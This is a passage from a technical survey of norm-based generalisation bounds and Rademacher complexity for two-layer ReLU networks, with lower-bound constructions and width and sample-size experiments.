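For Gaussian noise, the expected length is at least √(2/π)‖X‖_F, which raises the constant in the lower bound to about 0.40. The upper bound is 2κ‖X‖_F/n in both cases, so a better proof could reduce its constant by a factor of at most 5.7 for random signs and 5.0 for Gaussians. In the worked example with κ = 10, γ = 1 and 10,000 inputs of length 1, the complexity term was 0.40, and a sharper estimate of the class's complexity could not bring it below 0.07.

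Limits on the Frobenius norms give the same result. If ‖W‖_F ≤ A and ‖v‖ ≤ C, splitting each norm equally between the two units produces every linear function with ‖w‖ ≤ AC/2, so AC replaces κ.

Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, use the same pair of units for networks with 1-norm limits. They feed the pair a single input coordinate and get a lower bound of κ₁/(2√2 n) times the length of the longest column of X. The corresponding upper bound is larger by a constant and a factor of √(2 ln(2d)). This logarithm is also unavoidable for some data. If the columns of X resemble d independent sequences of random signs, the network can use whichever coordinate best matches the noise, and the best of d matches grows with √(ln d).

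### Limits on each hidden unit

Now take the class in which Neyshabur and colleagues limit each |v_j| by α_j and each ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖ by β_j, with zero starting weights. The supremum again splits into a sum over units, and the linear trick works on each unit separately. The correlation of w·x with the noise is the difference between the correlations of φ(w·x) and φ(−w·x), so at least one of these is half as large in absolute value. It follows that

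R_S(F) ≥ (1/(2√2 n)) Σ_j α_j β_j ‖X‖_F

for every data set. The upper bound has 2 in place of 1/(2√2).

Neyshabur and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, but for a smaller class in which the spectral norm of W is also at most the largest β_j. Their theorem assumes zero starting weights, equal numbers of input dimensions and hidden units, and at least that many examples. It also holds only for specially built inputs.

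The construction is simplest when m is a power of 2 and divides n. The inputs form m equal groups, and every input in group k has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, so the hidden units receive column k of W. The construction also uses a Hadamard matrix with entries ±1/√m, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. W is chosen after seeing the random signs. If the signs in group k have a positive sum, column k of W is the k-th Hadamard column with entry j multiplied by β_j. Otherwise, column k is zero.

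With every output weight v_j set to α_j, the network's output on a group with positive total noise is the sum of α_jβ_j/√m over the positive entries of the column. Reversing the column's sign where necessary makes this at least half of the sum over all entries. The network therefore outputs at least Σ_j α_jβ_j/(2√m) on groups with positive total noise and zero on the rest. Averaging over the noise gives a complexity of at least 0.18 Σ_j α_jβ_j‖X‖_F/n. The same bound holds for other sizes of m and n, with a smaller constant.

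### Why the spectral norm is too weak

This construction has a consequence for the choice of norm. Let all the α_j be equal and all the β_j be equal. Then Σ_j α_jβ_j is √m times the product of the limits on ‖v‖ and ‖W‖_σ. A class that limits only those two norms can therefore have a complexity of at least

0.18 √m ‖v‖ ‖W‖_σ ‖X‖_F/n,

where the norms stand for their limits. Without the ReLU, the network would compute the linear function (Wᵀv)·x, and the complexity would be at most ‖v‖‖W‖_σ‖X‖_F/n. With 1,024 hidden units, the ReLU raises it at least 5.7-fold.

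Applying a nonlinear function to each entry of a matrix can greatly increase its spectral norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 has spectral norm 1, but replacing each entry by its absolute value gives a matrix with spectral norm √2. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) extends this example to large matrices. An m-by-m matrix with random entries ±1/√m has an expected spectral norm below a fixed constant for every m, while its matrix of absolute values has spectral norm √m.

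Golowich and colleagues had already found a dependence on width for a family of norms called the Schatten p-norms. The Schatten p-norm of W is the p-norm of the list of its singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. It equals the Frobenius norm at p = 2 and approaches the spectral norm as p grows. For p above 2, their lower bound contains the factor m^(1/2 − 1/p), which is m^(1/4) at p = 4 and √m for the spectral norm. At p = 2 the factor is 1. However, their construction needs a network with many outputs, and Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the factor for the spectral norm is really the square root of the number of outputs. The Hadamard construction shows that the width matters even with one output.

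Vardi and colleagues also object to all these results. A lower bound on the complexity of a network's outputs does not show that learning needs more data, because the ramp loss ignores how far an output lies beyond the margin. For linear functions of two inputs with ‖w‖ ≤ 1,000, and 10,000 examples of length 1, the Rademacher complexity is at least 7. But the VC dimension is 2, so the gap between training and test error rates is only of order √(2/10,000) ≈ 0.014.

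They therefore prove a lower bound on the fat-shattering dimension, which does imply a minimum number of examples for learning from an arbitrary distribution. For inputs of length at most 1, ReLU networks with limited ‖v‖ and ‖W‖_σ can shatter a number of points of order

m‖v‖²‖W‖_σ²/ε²

with margin ε. The input dimension must be large enough, and the expression itself must exceed a constant times 1 + ‖W‖_σ² + m. The required sample size is therefore proportional to the width. A limit on ‖W‖_F instead of ‖W‖_σ removes the width, and Vardi and colleagues prove an upper bound of order ‖v‖²‖W‖_F²/ε², apart from logarithms. The two results fit together, because ‖W‖_F² can be as large as m‖W‖_σ².

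### Smooth activations

The fat-shattering bound depends on the ReLU's kink at zero. It requires |φ(t) + φ(−t)|/t to stay above a positive constant for all t between 0 and 1, which is impossible if φ(0) = 0 and φ is differentiable at zero. Vardi and colleagues show that limiting the spectral norm is enough for sufficiently smooth activations.

The activation φ(t) = t² shows how this can happen. The network computes

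Σ_j v_j (w_j·x)² = xᵀMx, where M = Wᵀ diag(v) W

and diag(v) is the matrix with the output weights on its diagonal. This is a linear function of the d² products of input coordinates, with the entries of M as its weights. The Frobenius norm of M is at most ‖v‖‖W‖_σ². For inputs of length at most 1, the bound for linear functions then gives a complexity of at most ‖v‖‖W‖_σ²/√n at every width.

Higher powers work the same way, with the k-th power contributing ‖W‖_σ^k. The argument therefore extends term by term to any activation with a power series whose coefficients shrink fast enough for the sum to stay finite. Vardi and colleagues list polynomials, the S-shaped error function and suitably smoothed versions of the ReLU as examples. They also find that bounding the spectral norm is enough for some convolutional networks, where hidden units share weights and so W cannot be an arbitrary matrix.

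### Lower bounds around non-zero starting weights

The Hadamard construction starts from zero weights. Lei and Xie prove a lower bound for ReLU networks with one output, ‖W − W0‖_F ≤ R_W and ‖v‖ ≤ R_V. Let r₀ be the length of the shortest starting vector w_j⁰. If R_W ≥ r₀, then

R_S(F) ≥ (R_W − r₀)R_V‖X‖_F/(4√2 n) + R_V h₀/(2√2 √n),

where h₀ is again the root mean square length of the hidden layer's output before training.

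The proof uses two subclasses of the full class. In the first, only the unit with the shortest starting vector, of length r₀, has a non-zero output weight. Moving that vector to the origin uses r₀ of the allowed distance, leaving a single ReLU unit with weights of length up to R_W − r₀. In the second, the hidden weights stay at W0 and only the output weights vary, so the functions are linear in the hidden layer's outputs. The complexity of the full class is at least the average of the lower bounds for the two subclasses.

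Both terms match terms in the upper bound, apart from constants and the factor c_m, which grows like the square root of ln m. The paper's abstract calls the result tight up to a constant factor, but the main text says "up to a logarithmic factor", which is the accurate description when the logarithmic term dominates.

Lei and Xie call the condition R_W ≥ r₀ mild because it concerns only one unit, but a trained network can violate it. With 1,024 inputs and starting weights of variance 2/d, the shortest of 2^18 starting vectors has length r₀ of about 1.3, so the theorem would not cover the earlier example in which training moved the weights by a total distance of 1. With variance 2/m, r₀ is below 0.1 and the theorem applies.

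For wide networks, a different smaller class avoids the condition. In this class, every output weight equals R_V/√m and each hidden unit's weights move by at most R_W/√m from their initial values. With R_W = 1 and 2^18 units, each unit moves by at most 0.002, whereas with variance 2/d a typical w_j⁰·x has size 0.04. The input to the ReLU therefore stays positive throughout for about 48% of unit-input pairs. For those pairs, the unit's output changes linearly with its weights, and the noise on the unit's other inputs can only raise the expected supremum. Summing over the units gives a complexity of at least about 0.34 R_W R_V/√n for inputs of length 1.

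The same argument covers the initialisation-based path norm κ₀. Every network with ‖W − W0‖_F ≤ κ₀/R_V and ‖v‖ ≤ R_V has an initialisation-based path norm of at most κ₀. Replacing R_W by κ₀/R_V therefore gives a lower bound of order κ₀/√n for the class that also limits κ₀. A better proof could remove the logarithm of the width or reduce the constants, but could not replace κ₀ with something of smaller order.

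### When only a few units are active

Lower bounds also depend on the other assumptions that define the class. In many networks each input activates only a small share of the hidden units, though different inputs activate different units. *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) studies ReLU networks in which at most k of the m units are active on any input from a fixed set. Unit j has a bias b_j and computes φ(w_j·x − b_j). For each unit, |v_j|‖w_j‖ is at most a and |v_j b_j| is at most b, and inputs have length at most 1.

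Without the limit on active units, the path norm can be ma and the complexity is of order ma/√n when the biases are zero. With the limit, Li and colleagues obtain

R_S(F) ≤ C a · min{k, √(mk/n) (ln 2n)^(3/2)} + kb/√n,

where C is a constant. The √(mk) comes from counting. If unit j is active on n_j of the examples, its correlation with the noise is of order a√n_j before dividing by n. The n_j add up to at most kn, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of the √n_j is at most √(mkn). The harder part of the proof deals with the fact that the network can choose which units are active after seeing the noise. This is the source of the logarithms.

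The lower bound has the same form as the upper bound but without the logarithms, and it holds for specially constructed inputs with at least m/k dimensions. The network has about m/k clusters of k identical units, each cluster responding to one of m/k perpendicular inputs. Only k units are ever active at once, but each cluster can have its own sign, so the network can match the noise separately on each input. If 100 of 10,000 units are active on each input, the complexity falls by a factor of √(m/k) = 10, not 100. At realistic sample sizes, the upper bound is far too loose to show this improvement. For 10,000 examples, the logarithmic factor alone is about 31, and the proof gives a C above 400.

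The answer also depends on which inputs the limit on active units covers. Suppose there are no biases and the limit holds for every input of length at most 1. Some such input x has w_j·x ≠ 0 for every non-zero unit j. Each non-zero unit is then active on exactly one of x and −x, and at most k units are active on each, so the network has at most 2k non-zero units and its width has no effect. Biases allow a cluster to respond only to inputs close to its own direction, and the dependence on width returns.

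| Inputs on which at most k units are active | Biases | Largest complexity, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable finite set | none | a√(mk/n) |
| All inputs of length at most 1 | none | ka/√n |
| All inputs of length at most 1 | b at least 0.87a | a√(mk/n) + kb/√n |

The table assumes that n is at least m/k. The first and third rows also assume that the inputs have enough dimensions, though the third needs only about 16 ln(2m/k). All three rows require the limit on active units to hold on a set of inputs chosen before seeing the data, so counting the active units on the training examples is not enough.

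### How fast the gap can shrink with more data

Nearly all the bounds so far fall as 1/√n, which is the right order for the worst gap in a class. This follows because if a class contains both f and −f, its Rademacher complexity is at least the root mean square of f on the sample divided by √(2n). This argument also improves a result of Maiale and colleagues, whose lower bound for smooth activations falls as 1/n. Their class contains such pairs, so its complexity cannot fall faster than 1/√n unless the inputs shrink.

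The gap behaves in the same way. Suppose the labels are coin flips and the class contains only the two constant predictions. Both have an error rate of one half on new data, but one usually does slightly better on the training set by luck. With 10,000 examples, the expected worst gap is about 0.004, and it falls as 1/√n.

Excess risk can fall faster. It is the difference L(f) − L(f*) between the population loss of the chosen function f and that of the best function f* in the class. For squared error, and for a class that contains all averages of its members, the expected value of (f − f*)² is at most the excess risk, so a function with a small excess risk must be close to f*. If outputs and labels are bounded, its loss is also close to that of f* on most examples, and the difference between the two losses fluctuates less.

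Local complexity uses this. Let ψ(r) be the complexity of the differences f − f* whose root mean square is at most r. If the chosen function is within r of f*, its excess risk is at most of order ψ(r), which may put it closer to f* than r. Repeating this step shrinks r until r² is about ψ(r), and that r² bounds the excess risk. A full proof adds a small term for random fluctuations. For a linear model with p parameters, ψ(r) is about r√(p/n), which gives an excess risk of order p/n instead of √(p/n).

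For two-layer networks, ψ can be estimated from the metric entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to accuracy ε. Liu and colleagues show that for ReLU networks with a limited 1-norm path norm, this grows no faster than ε^(−q), where q = 2d/(d + 2). Adding up the contributions of finer and finer approximations gives

ψ(r) ≈ (1/√n) ∫₀^r ε^(−q/2) dε, which is proportional to r^(1 − q/2)/√n.

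Setting this equal to r² gives r² ≈ n^(−2/(2 + q)) = n^(−(d + 2)/(2d + 2)), which is the rate of Liu and colleagues given earlier. For a closely related class, they also quote a minimax rate of n^(−(d + 3)/(2d + 3)), which is the best any method can achieve in the worst case. It is unclear how the constant in the minimax rate depends on d.

| Input dimensions d | Exponent of Liu and colleagues | Minimax exponent | Their rate relative to 1/√n at n = 13,007 |
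|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.565 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.507 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 0.5005 | 0.5007 | 0.995 |

A small excess risk does not imply a small generalisation gap. Even for the fixed function f*, the training loss differs from the population loss by order 1/√n, unless f* has the same loss on every example.

The argument for squared error relies on curvature, which the ramp loss lacks. For one bounded loss that is linear in the output, Li and colleagues prove that no learning method can guarantee an excess risk below order √(m/(kn)) when n is at least m/k. They divide the network's outputs by k(a + b), require biases comparable to the weights, and allow noisy labels. Their result does not cover the case where some network in the class fits the labels exactly.

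### The networks behind the lower bounds

In most of these complexity proofs, the choice of network depends on the noise. In the linear construction, the weights point along Σ σ_i x_i, so for fixed inputs the random signs σ_i determine their direction. Suppose the inputs are n = 10,000 perpendicular vectors of length 1 and the path norm is at most κ = 10. The network then outputs σ_i κ/(2√n) = 0.05σ_i on input x_i. It fits every random label with a margin of 0.05, but its error rate on new coin-flip labels is one half.

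The class contains networks that correlate strongly with the noise, so no complexity bound that uses only the path norm and ‖X‖_F can be of smaller order. But the class also contains many networks that hardly correlate with the noise, and gradient descent on real labels may return one of those.

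## Bounds computed on trained networks of increasing width

Experimenters train networks of many widths with gradient descent, measure the norms of the final weights and put them into the formulas to see how large the upper bounds are. Increasing the width is a demanding test because the measured generalisation gap usually stays level or falls as a network grows, while many of the norms rise.

### Test error past the point of perfect fit

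Neyshabur and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, the MNIST handwritten digits and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They used 13 widths, doubling from 8 to 32,768 hidden units. They trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64 and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and used no weight decay or other explicit regularisation. Each run ended when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 or after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

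On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as width increased well beyond that. The generalisation gap also fell, since it equals the test error when training error is zero. Wider networks needed fewer epochs to reach the target loss.

On CIFAR-10, the spectral and Frobenius norms of the hidden-layer weights W first fell and then rose with width, the Frobenius norm rising faster, while the distance from initialisation, ‖W − W0‖_F, fell. The growth therefore came from the random starting weights, not from training. In small networks, a unit's trained weight vector was almost perpendicular to its starting vector, whereas in large networks the two were almost parallel. In the output layer, the norm and the distance from initialisation were close to each other and both fell with width, so the starting weights matter much less there.

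If each of m units moves a distance of c/√m, then ‖W − W0‖_F equals c at every width. This norm fell as width increased, so the typical unit's distance shrank faster than 1/√m. The norm for the output weights also fell, so the same reasoning applies to them. Up to a constant factor, the product of the two norms is an upper bound on the initialisation-based path norm κ₀, so this bound falls too.

Neyshabur and colleagues explain the trend by considering an infinitely wide network. Its random hidden units already include every feature the task could require, so training the output layer alone can minimise the training loss. As networks get wider, the hidden weights therefore need to change less during training.

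### Which bounds fell with width

The same paper evaluates its own bound and several older ones at widths from 64 to 32,768, with all constants and logarithms included. For each network, it sets γ to the 5th percentile of the training margins. At least 95% of the training examples then have zero ramp loss, so the average is at most about 0.05. Setting γ this way also lets a network's larger margins offset its larger weights.

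Only the paper's own bound fell as width increased. The older norm-based bounds fell at first and then rose, for reasons visible in their formulas:

- Bartlett and Mendelson's bound uses the 1-norm of the output weights. If m weights each have a size of about 1/√m, their 1-norm is about √m.
- The product of Frobenius norms includes the random starting weights.
- A 2017 bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky does measure from initialisation, but it adds up the units' distances instead of their squares. When all units move equally far, that sum is √m times the Frobenius norm.
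- A PAC-Bayes bound from 2018 multiplies the distance from initialisation by √m explicitly.

The new bound on the generalisation gap scales as √(C/n), where C is an effective capacity and n is the number of training examples, so it is vacuous once C reaches n. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that C was still much larger than n.

On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 examples and 3,072 inputs, the new bound became smaller than the VC bound only above 1,024 hidden units. At that width the hidden layer has about 3.1 million weights, and a rough calculation using this number as C gives a limit on the gap of about 8. At 32,768 units, by another rough calculation, the term that comes from covering all possible limits on the units is about 5.4 by itself.

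In this experiment, the bound therefore follows the trend in test error but does not match its size. The shared trend is only modest evidence for the bound, because any quantity that falls with width would correlate with test error across these networks. The experiment does count against the older norms, which rose as test error fell.

### Distance from initialisation in deeper networks

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, measured the distance from initialisation in networks with four hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one set of runs, training continued until at least 99% of the MNIST examples had a margin of 10 or more. This makes networks of different widths comparable, because all must reach the same margins. Other runs minimised the squared error and stopped at a fixed loss, which in some cases was about 10% of the initial loss.

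In most runs, the distance stayed constant or fell as width increased. At very large widths it sometimes rose slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of the width. This agrees with the two-layer results, so those results are less likely to depend on one architecture or stopping rule.

With clean labels, the distance from initialisation typically grew with the sample size n at a rate between n^0.25 and n^0.4. Replacing some labels with random ones increased it further, especially when the training set was large. If two-layer networks follow the same pattern at a fixed margin, a bound proportional to ‖W − W0‖_F/√n shrinks at a rate between n^(−0.25) and n^(−0.1). A hundredfold increase in data would then reduce the bound by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.2, compared with 10 if the distance stayed constant.

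Nagarajan and Kolter also argue against measuring weights from zero. An untrained network does not depend on the data, so its training and population losses are close at any width, but the product of its layers' norms grows with width. They proved a width-independent complexity bound for linear networks and left open whether one exists for nonlinear networks. The later bounds based on distance from initialisation largely settle that question for two-layer networks, apart from logarithmic factors and the effect of the starting weights.

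### A bound below 1 at 262,144 units

Lei and Xie (2026) ran the most direct test of whether such a bound can be numerically useful. They trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell either the digit 1 from the digit 7 in MNIST (6,742 and 6,265 training images) or airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 (5,000 images of each). Widths ran from 64 hidden units to 262,144 for MNIST and 131,072 for CIFAR-10. They trained each setting with five random seeds. All inputs were unit vectors with 1,024 entries.

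They compared their bound with the VC bound, the standard path-norm bound and most of the norm-based bounds described so far, including that of Neyshabur and colleagues. They left out Daniely and Granot's bound. They dropped the smoothness parameter, which is infinite for the ReLU, from Magen and Shamir's bound, so the comparison with that bound is only indicative.

On MNIST, κ₀ was much smaller than the standard path norm and barely changed with width. The full bound, including all constants, was the only one that stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks. The widest MNIST network has about 20,000 weights per training example.

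Lei and Xie's bound is the only one they compared that achieves this, though they describe it as the only existing one. Wang and Ma had already reported non-vacuous bounds based on Rademacher complexity in *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD* (2022). Their method bounds how much a parameter norm can grow during training. The resulting generalisation bounds depend on the loss along the whole training path and apply to networks with many layers, including convolutional ones.

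### How much of the bound comes from training

Lei and Xie's formula is positive even for an untrained network, because rounding up the norms leaves "+1" terms and the starting weights add a separate term. The table gives their bound and the standard path-norm bound for the MNIST task before training, with γ = 1 and δ = 0.05. The calculations use an assumed ratio of 0.7 between ‖X‖_σ and ‖X‖_F, which is plausible for digits because pixel values are never negative, so the images point in broadly similar directions. The output weights always have variance 2/m, and the hidden weights have variance 2/d or 2/m, the two conventions for Kaiming initialisation.

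| Hidden units | Standard path norm, variance 2/d | Lei and Xie, variance 2/d | Standard path norm, variance 2/m | Lei and Xie, variance 2/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 1.89 | 0.27 |
| 1,024 | 1.89 | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.28 |
| 16,384 | 7.3 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 0.30 |
| 262,144 | 28.8 | 0.94 | 1.89 | 0.31 |

With variance 2/d, the standard bound is also below 1 for the narrowest networks. Measuring from initialisation then tightens the bound modestly at 64 units and about thirtyfold at 262,144 units.

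Each unit of κ₀ adds between 0.17 and 0.22 to Lei and Xie's bound. At the largest width, the bound can stay below 1 only if κ₀ is below about 3 with variance 2/m, or about 0.25 with variance 2/d. Wide networks may meet the second limit, although it is strict. With variance 2/d and 262,144 units, the squared gradient of the output is about 256 with respect to the output weights and 1 with respect to the hidden weights. Small steps therefore change the output almost entirely through the output weights, much as Neyshabur and colleagues describe for infinite width. Lei and Xie say that their bound depends very little on width, which fits variance 2/m better than 2/d.

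The short training also kept κ₀ small. One epoch on MNIST is 51 batches, and Lei and Xie used a step size of 0.001 with momentum 0.9, so each batch moves the weights by at most 0.01 times the length of its gradient. For the hidden layer, that length is at most about 0.5 at the start, whatever the width. If it stayed within that limit, the hidden layer could move by at most about 0.26 in one epoch and about 5 in 20 epochs. The small number of steps would then be enough by itself to limit the distance from initialisation, regardless of width.

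### What a value below 1 guarantees

The stricter standard of Gastpar and colleagues requires a guaranteed error rate to be lower than the rate from guessing. Always answering "1" on the MNIST task gives an error rate of 48% on the training images, and guessing on the CIFAR-10 task gives 50%.

Lei and Xie's bound limits only the gap, so a limit on the error rate must also include the ramp loss on the training set. For example, the outputs of an untrained network with 64 hidden units have a typical size of only 0.04, so its average ramp loss at γ = 1 is about 0.98. The bound on its gap is about 0.23, well below 1, but the implied limit on its error rate is 1.21.

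For a trained network on the MNIST task, the ramp loss and the bound must add up to less than 0.48 to improve on guessing. If the ramp loss were 0.1, the bound would have to be below 0.38. With hidden-weight variance 2/d, the bound at 16,384 units exceeds 0.38 even before training. With variance 2/m, it would stay below 0.38 at that width only if training raised κ₀ to no more than about 0.4. Lei and Xie's plots compare the bounds with one another and not with measured test errors or training ramp losses, so they do not establish that any of the networks has a guarantee better than guessing, or show how many times larger the bound is than the actual gap.

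The stopping rule also leaves it unclear how well the networks fit their training data. Training ended when the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 epochs for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. If 0.1 is an error rate, training could stop while a network still misclassified nearly a tenth of its training examples, or more if it reached the epoch limit. If 0.1 is the cross-entropy loss, a typical margin at stopping would be about 2.3. Neyshabur and colleagues trained to a loss of 0.01, which corresponds to a margin of at least 4.6 for a typical example.

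Fitting every example with large margins generally requires the weights to move further than reaching 90% accuracy does. With γ fixed at 1, once every margin exceeds 1, increasing the margins further raises the norms without reducing the ramp loss. A larger γ would partly offset the larger norms. Lei and Xie's experiments therefore show that a norm-based bound can stay below 1 for very wide, lightly trained networks on two fairly easy tasks, but they do not establish whether it does so when such networks interpolate the data.

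### PAC-Bayes bounds for randomised networks

Bounds that guarantee better performance than guessing had existed since 2017, but for stochastic networks, a different kind of predictor. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* used a two-class version of MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, and 55,000 training images. Its networks made almost no training errors. The paper also found that the best Rademacher bounds then available for ReLU networks were vacuous for networks trained this way.

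The paper instead replaces the trained weights with a Gaussian distribution and draws new weights from it for every prediction. The bound compares this distribution with a reference Gaussian fixed before seeing the data, centred on the random starting weights. If weight i has starting value w0_i, final mean w_i and final variance s_i, and the reference variance is λ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions is

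KL = ½ Σ_i [(w_i − w0_i)²/λ + s_i/λ − 1 − ln(s_i/λ)].

The first term is the squared distance from initialisation, divided by λ. The other three sum to zero when s_i = λ. A weight that can vary as widely as the reference distribution without hurting accuracy therefore adds to the divergence only through the distance it moved, so a network with hundreds of thousands of weights can still have a small divergence.

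A further round of 200,000 gradient descent steps adjusts the means and variances to minimise the bound. The results for one hidden layer were as follows.

| | 600 hidden units | 1,200 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 471,000 | 943,000 |
| Test error of the trained network | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Training error of the randomised network | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Test error of the randomised network | 0.034 | 0.035 |
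| KL divergence | 5,144 | 5,977 |
| PAC-Bayes bound on the error | 0.161 | 0.179 |

Most of the first bound can be reconstructed from the table. Dividing 5,144 by the number of examples gives about 0.094. By the theorem, the KL divergence between a coin with the training error rate and one with the true error rate is at most this much, apart from small terms. With a training error of 0.028, the largest true error rate that satisfies this condition is about 0.16. A simpler version of the theorem adds the square root of half of 0.094 to the training error and gives about 0.24. The sharper version gives a lower bound on this network because the training error is close to zero.

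These values bound the error rate itself, with probability 0.965, and are far below the error rate of guessing. They are still nearly five times the test error of the randomised network. Doubling the width raised the bound by 11% although the test error hardly changed, so this bound also moves slightly in the wrong direction. When the 600-unit network was trained on random labels, the bound was 1.352, which is vacuous, as it should be for such labels.

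The comparison with Lei and Xie's result is loose, because the PAC-Bayes experiment used four times as many examples and a harder task. Its widest network with one hidden layer also had only 1,200 hidden units, a small fraction of Lei and Xie's largest width. But the PAC-Bayes networks fit their training data almost perfectly, whereas Lei and Xie's may not have.

The main limitation of the PAC-Bayes result is that it covers only the randomised network, not the original one, which was more accurate in these tests. The paper suggests that extending the guarantee to a network with fixed weights may require additional structure. Lei and Xie's bound applies directly to the trained network and needs only its norms and the training inputs, with no second round of optimisation.

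## Experiments that vary the sample size, the labels and the training settings

Besides depending on width, the generalisation gap usually shrinks with more training examples, widens when some labels are random, and can change with the step size or batch size. A bound that accounts for generalisation should change in the same way. Varying the number of examples, n, is an especially demanding test because n affects the bounds directly, through the factor 1/√n, and indirectly, through the norms of the trained weights, which may depend on n.

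### How growing norms offset extra data

For inputs of length 1, the main term of most norm-based bounds is a norm divided by γ√n, where γ is the margin and n is the number of examples. If the ratio of the norm to the margin grows like n^a, the term scales as n^(a − 1/2). The table shows the effect on a term that equals 0.8 at 1,000 examples.

| a | Scaling of the term | Value at 100,000 examples |
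|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−0.5) | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | n^(−0.3) | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | constant | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | n^0.2 | 2.0 |

When a bound multiplies several norms and divides by the margin, a is the sum of the norms' exponents minus the margin's exponent. For example, if ‖W − W0‖_F grows like n^0.3 while ‖v‖ and γ both grow like n^0.1, then a is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3.

For a fixed limit on the norm of the weights, the complexity of the class falls as 1/√n. If training on more data produces larger weights, the limit has to rise as well, so the bound can rise with n without contradicting the theorem behind it.

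### Recent sample-size tests on two-layer networks

Bounding the weights before training is one way to avoid the indirect dependence on n. Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, bound how large stochastic gradient descent can make them, given the step size, the number of steps and the strength of weight decay. They tested the result on networks with 1,000 ReLU units and 100 inputs, using between 250 and 5,000 examples. The measured gap fell as n^(−0.51) when they froze the output weights and as n^(−0.54) when they trained both layers, compared with n^(−0.5) in their theorem.

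This agreement is weak evidence, because the theorem assumes that the n examples in the average loss are independent of the training data. On fresh examples, the average loss of any fixed network approaches its expected loss at the rate 1/√n. The measured gaps are also about the size that ordinary sampling error would produce. The labels in this test are mostly noise, clipped to between −1 and 1. A network that always outputs zero would have an average gap of about 0.0039 on 5,000 fresh examples, and the fitted line for frozen output weights gives the same value. The bound is about 0.40, a hundred times larger. Without the independence assumption, the guaranteed rate is only n^(−1/(d + 1)) for one output. With d = 100 inputs, a hundredfold increase in data would reduce the bound by less than 5%.

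*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) tests two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units on noisy labels, each equal to a known function plus Gaussian noise. The networks are trained by gradient descent for 20,000 epochs with a step size of 0.4. The error is the average squared difference between the trained network and the true function at the training inputs. If a network memorised the noise completely, this error would equal the noise variance at every sample size n.

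The error instead fell as a power of n, and the exponent depended on how the inputs were distributed. In five dimensions, the error fell faster when the inputs lay further from the boundary of their region. When the inputs lay on 20 lines, the exponent hardly changed as the dimension of the surrounding space rose from 10 to 500. The norm-based bounds have no separate term for this geometry. For inputs of length 1, ‖X‖_F is √n however the inputs are arranged, so any difference in rate would have to come mostly from the trained weights.

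### Bounds that rose while test error fell

The best-known sample-size experiments come from Nagarajan and Kolter's paper on uniform convergence, and most of them use deeper networks. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with five layers of weights and 1,024 units per hidden layer on MNIST. They used stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The bounds can therefore be evaluated at γ = 10, with at most 1% of the training examples below that margin.

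Test error fell as n^(−0.43). Over the same range, the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Two bounds that contain this product, the 2017 bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and the 2018 PAC-Bayes bound, grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut test error by 63% but multiply the bounds by at least 4.8.

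The paper also includes a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units, for which Nagarajan and Kolter added the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues without its √(m/n) term. All three bounds were almost constant, falling at best as n^(−0.066), while test error fell as n^(−0.35). At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce the bounds by at most 14% and test error by 55%. The omitted term falls as 1/√n, but at 60,000 examples it would still be about 0.9 before multiplying by constants.

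| Network | Batch size | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, 50,000 hidden units | not specified | n^(−0.066) at best | n^(−0.35) |
| Five layers of weights, 1,024 units per hidden layer | 1 | n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) |
| Deeper network | 32 | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) |

In the deeper networks, the bounds also rose at other widths, growing as n^0.94 with 128 units per layer and as n^0.79 with 2,000. The two-layer result is less extreme, and Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds behaved better in shallower networks. But even with two layers, the ratio of norms to margin grew at about n^0.43, which cancels most of the benefit of extra data.

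Setting γ to the median margin did not solve the problem. In the deeper networks this margin grew as n^0.2, so the bounds grew as n^0.48 instead of n^0.68. Half the training examples also fall short of the median margin, which adds 0.5 to the bound on the error rate.

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the outputs grow, even after every prediction is right, so the weights can grow indefinitely. Squared error has a fixed target, but the distance from initialisation still grew as n^0.35 under it, so cross-entropy was not the only cause of the growth. A bound proportional to this distance divided by √n would fall as n^(−0.15), whereas the measured test loss fell as n^(−0.38).

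Nagarajan and Kolter also considered measuring distance from a better centre than the starting weights. They trained networks from the same start on two independent samples and found that the distance between the resulting weights also grew with n. This distance grew even when both runs used the same sample in a different order. Any ball containing all the trained networks must therefore grow with n, wherever its centre is. But networks on the straight line between two solutions had the same test error as the solutions, so much of the movement that raises the bounds seems to have little effect on test error.

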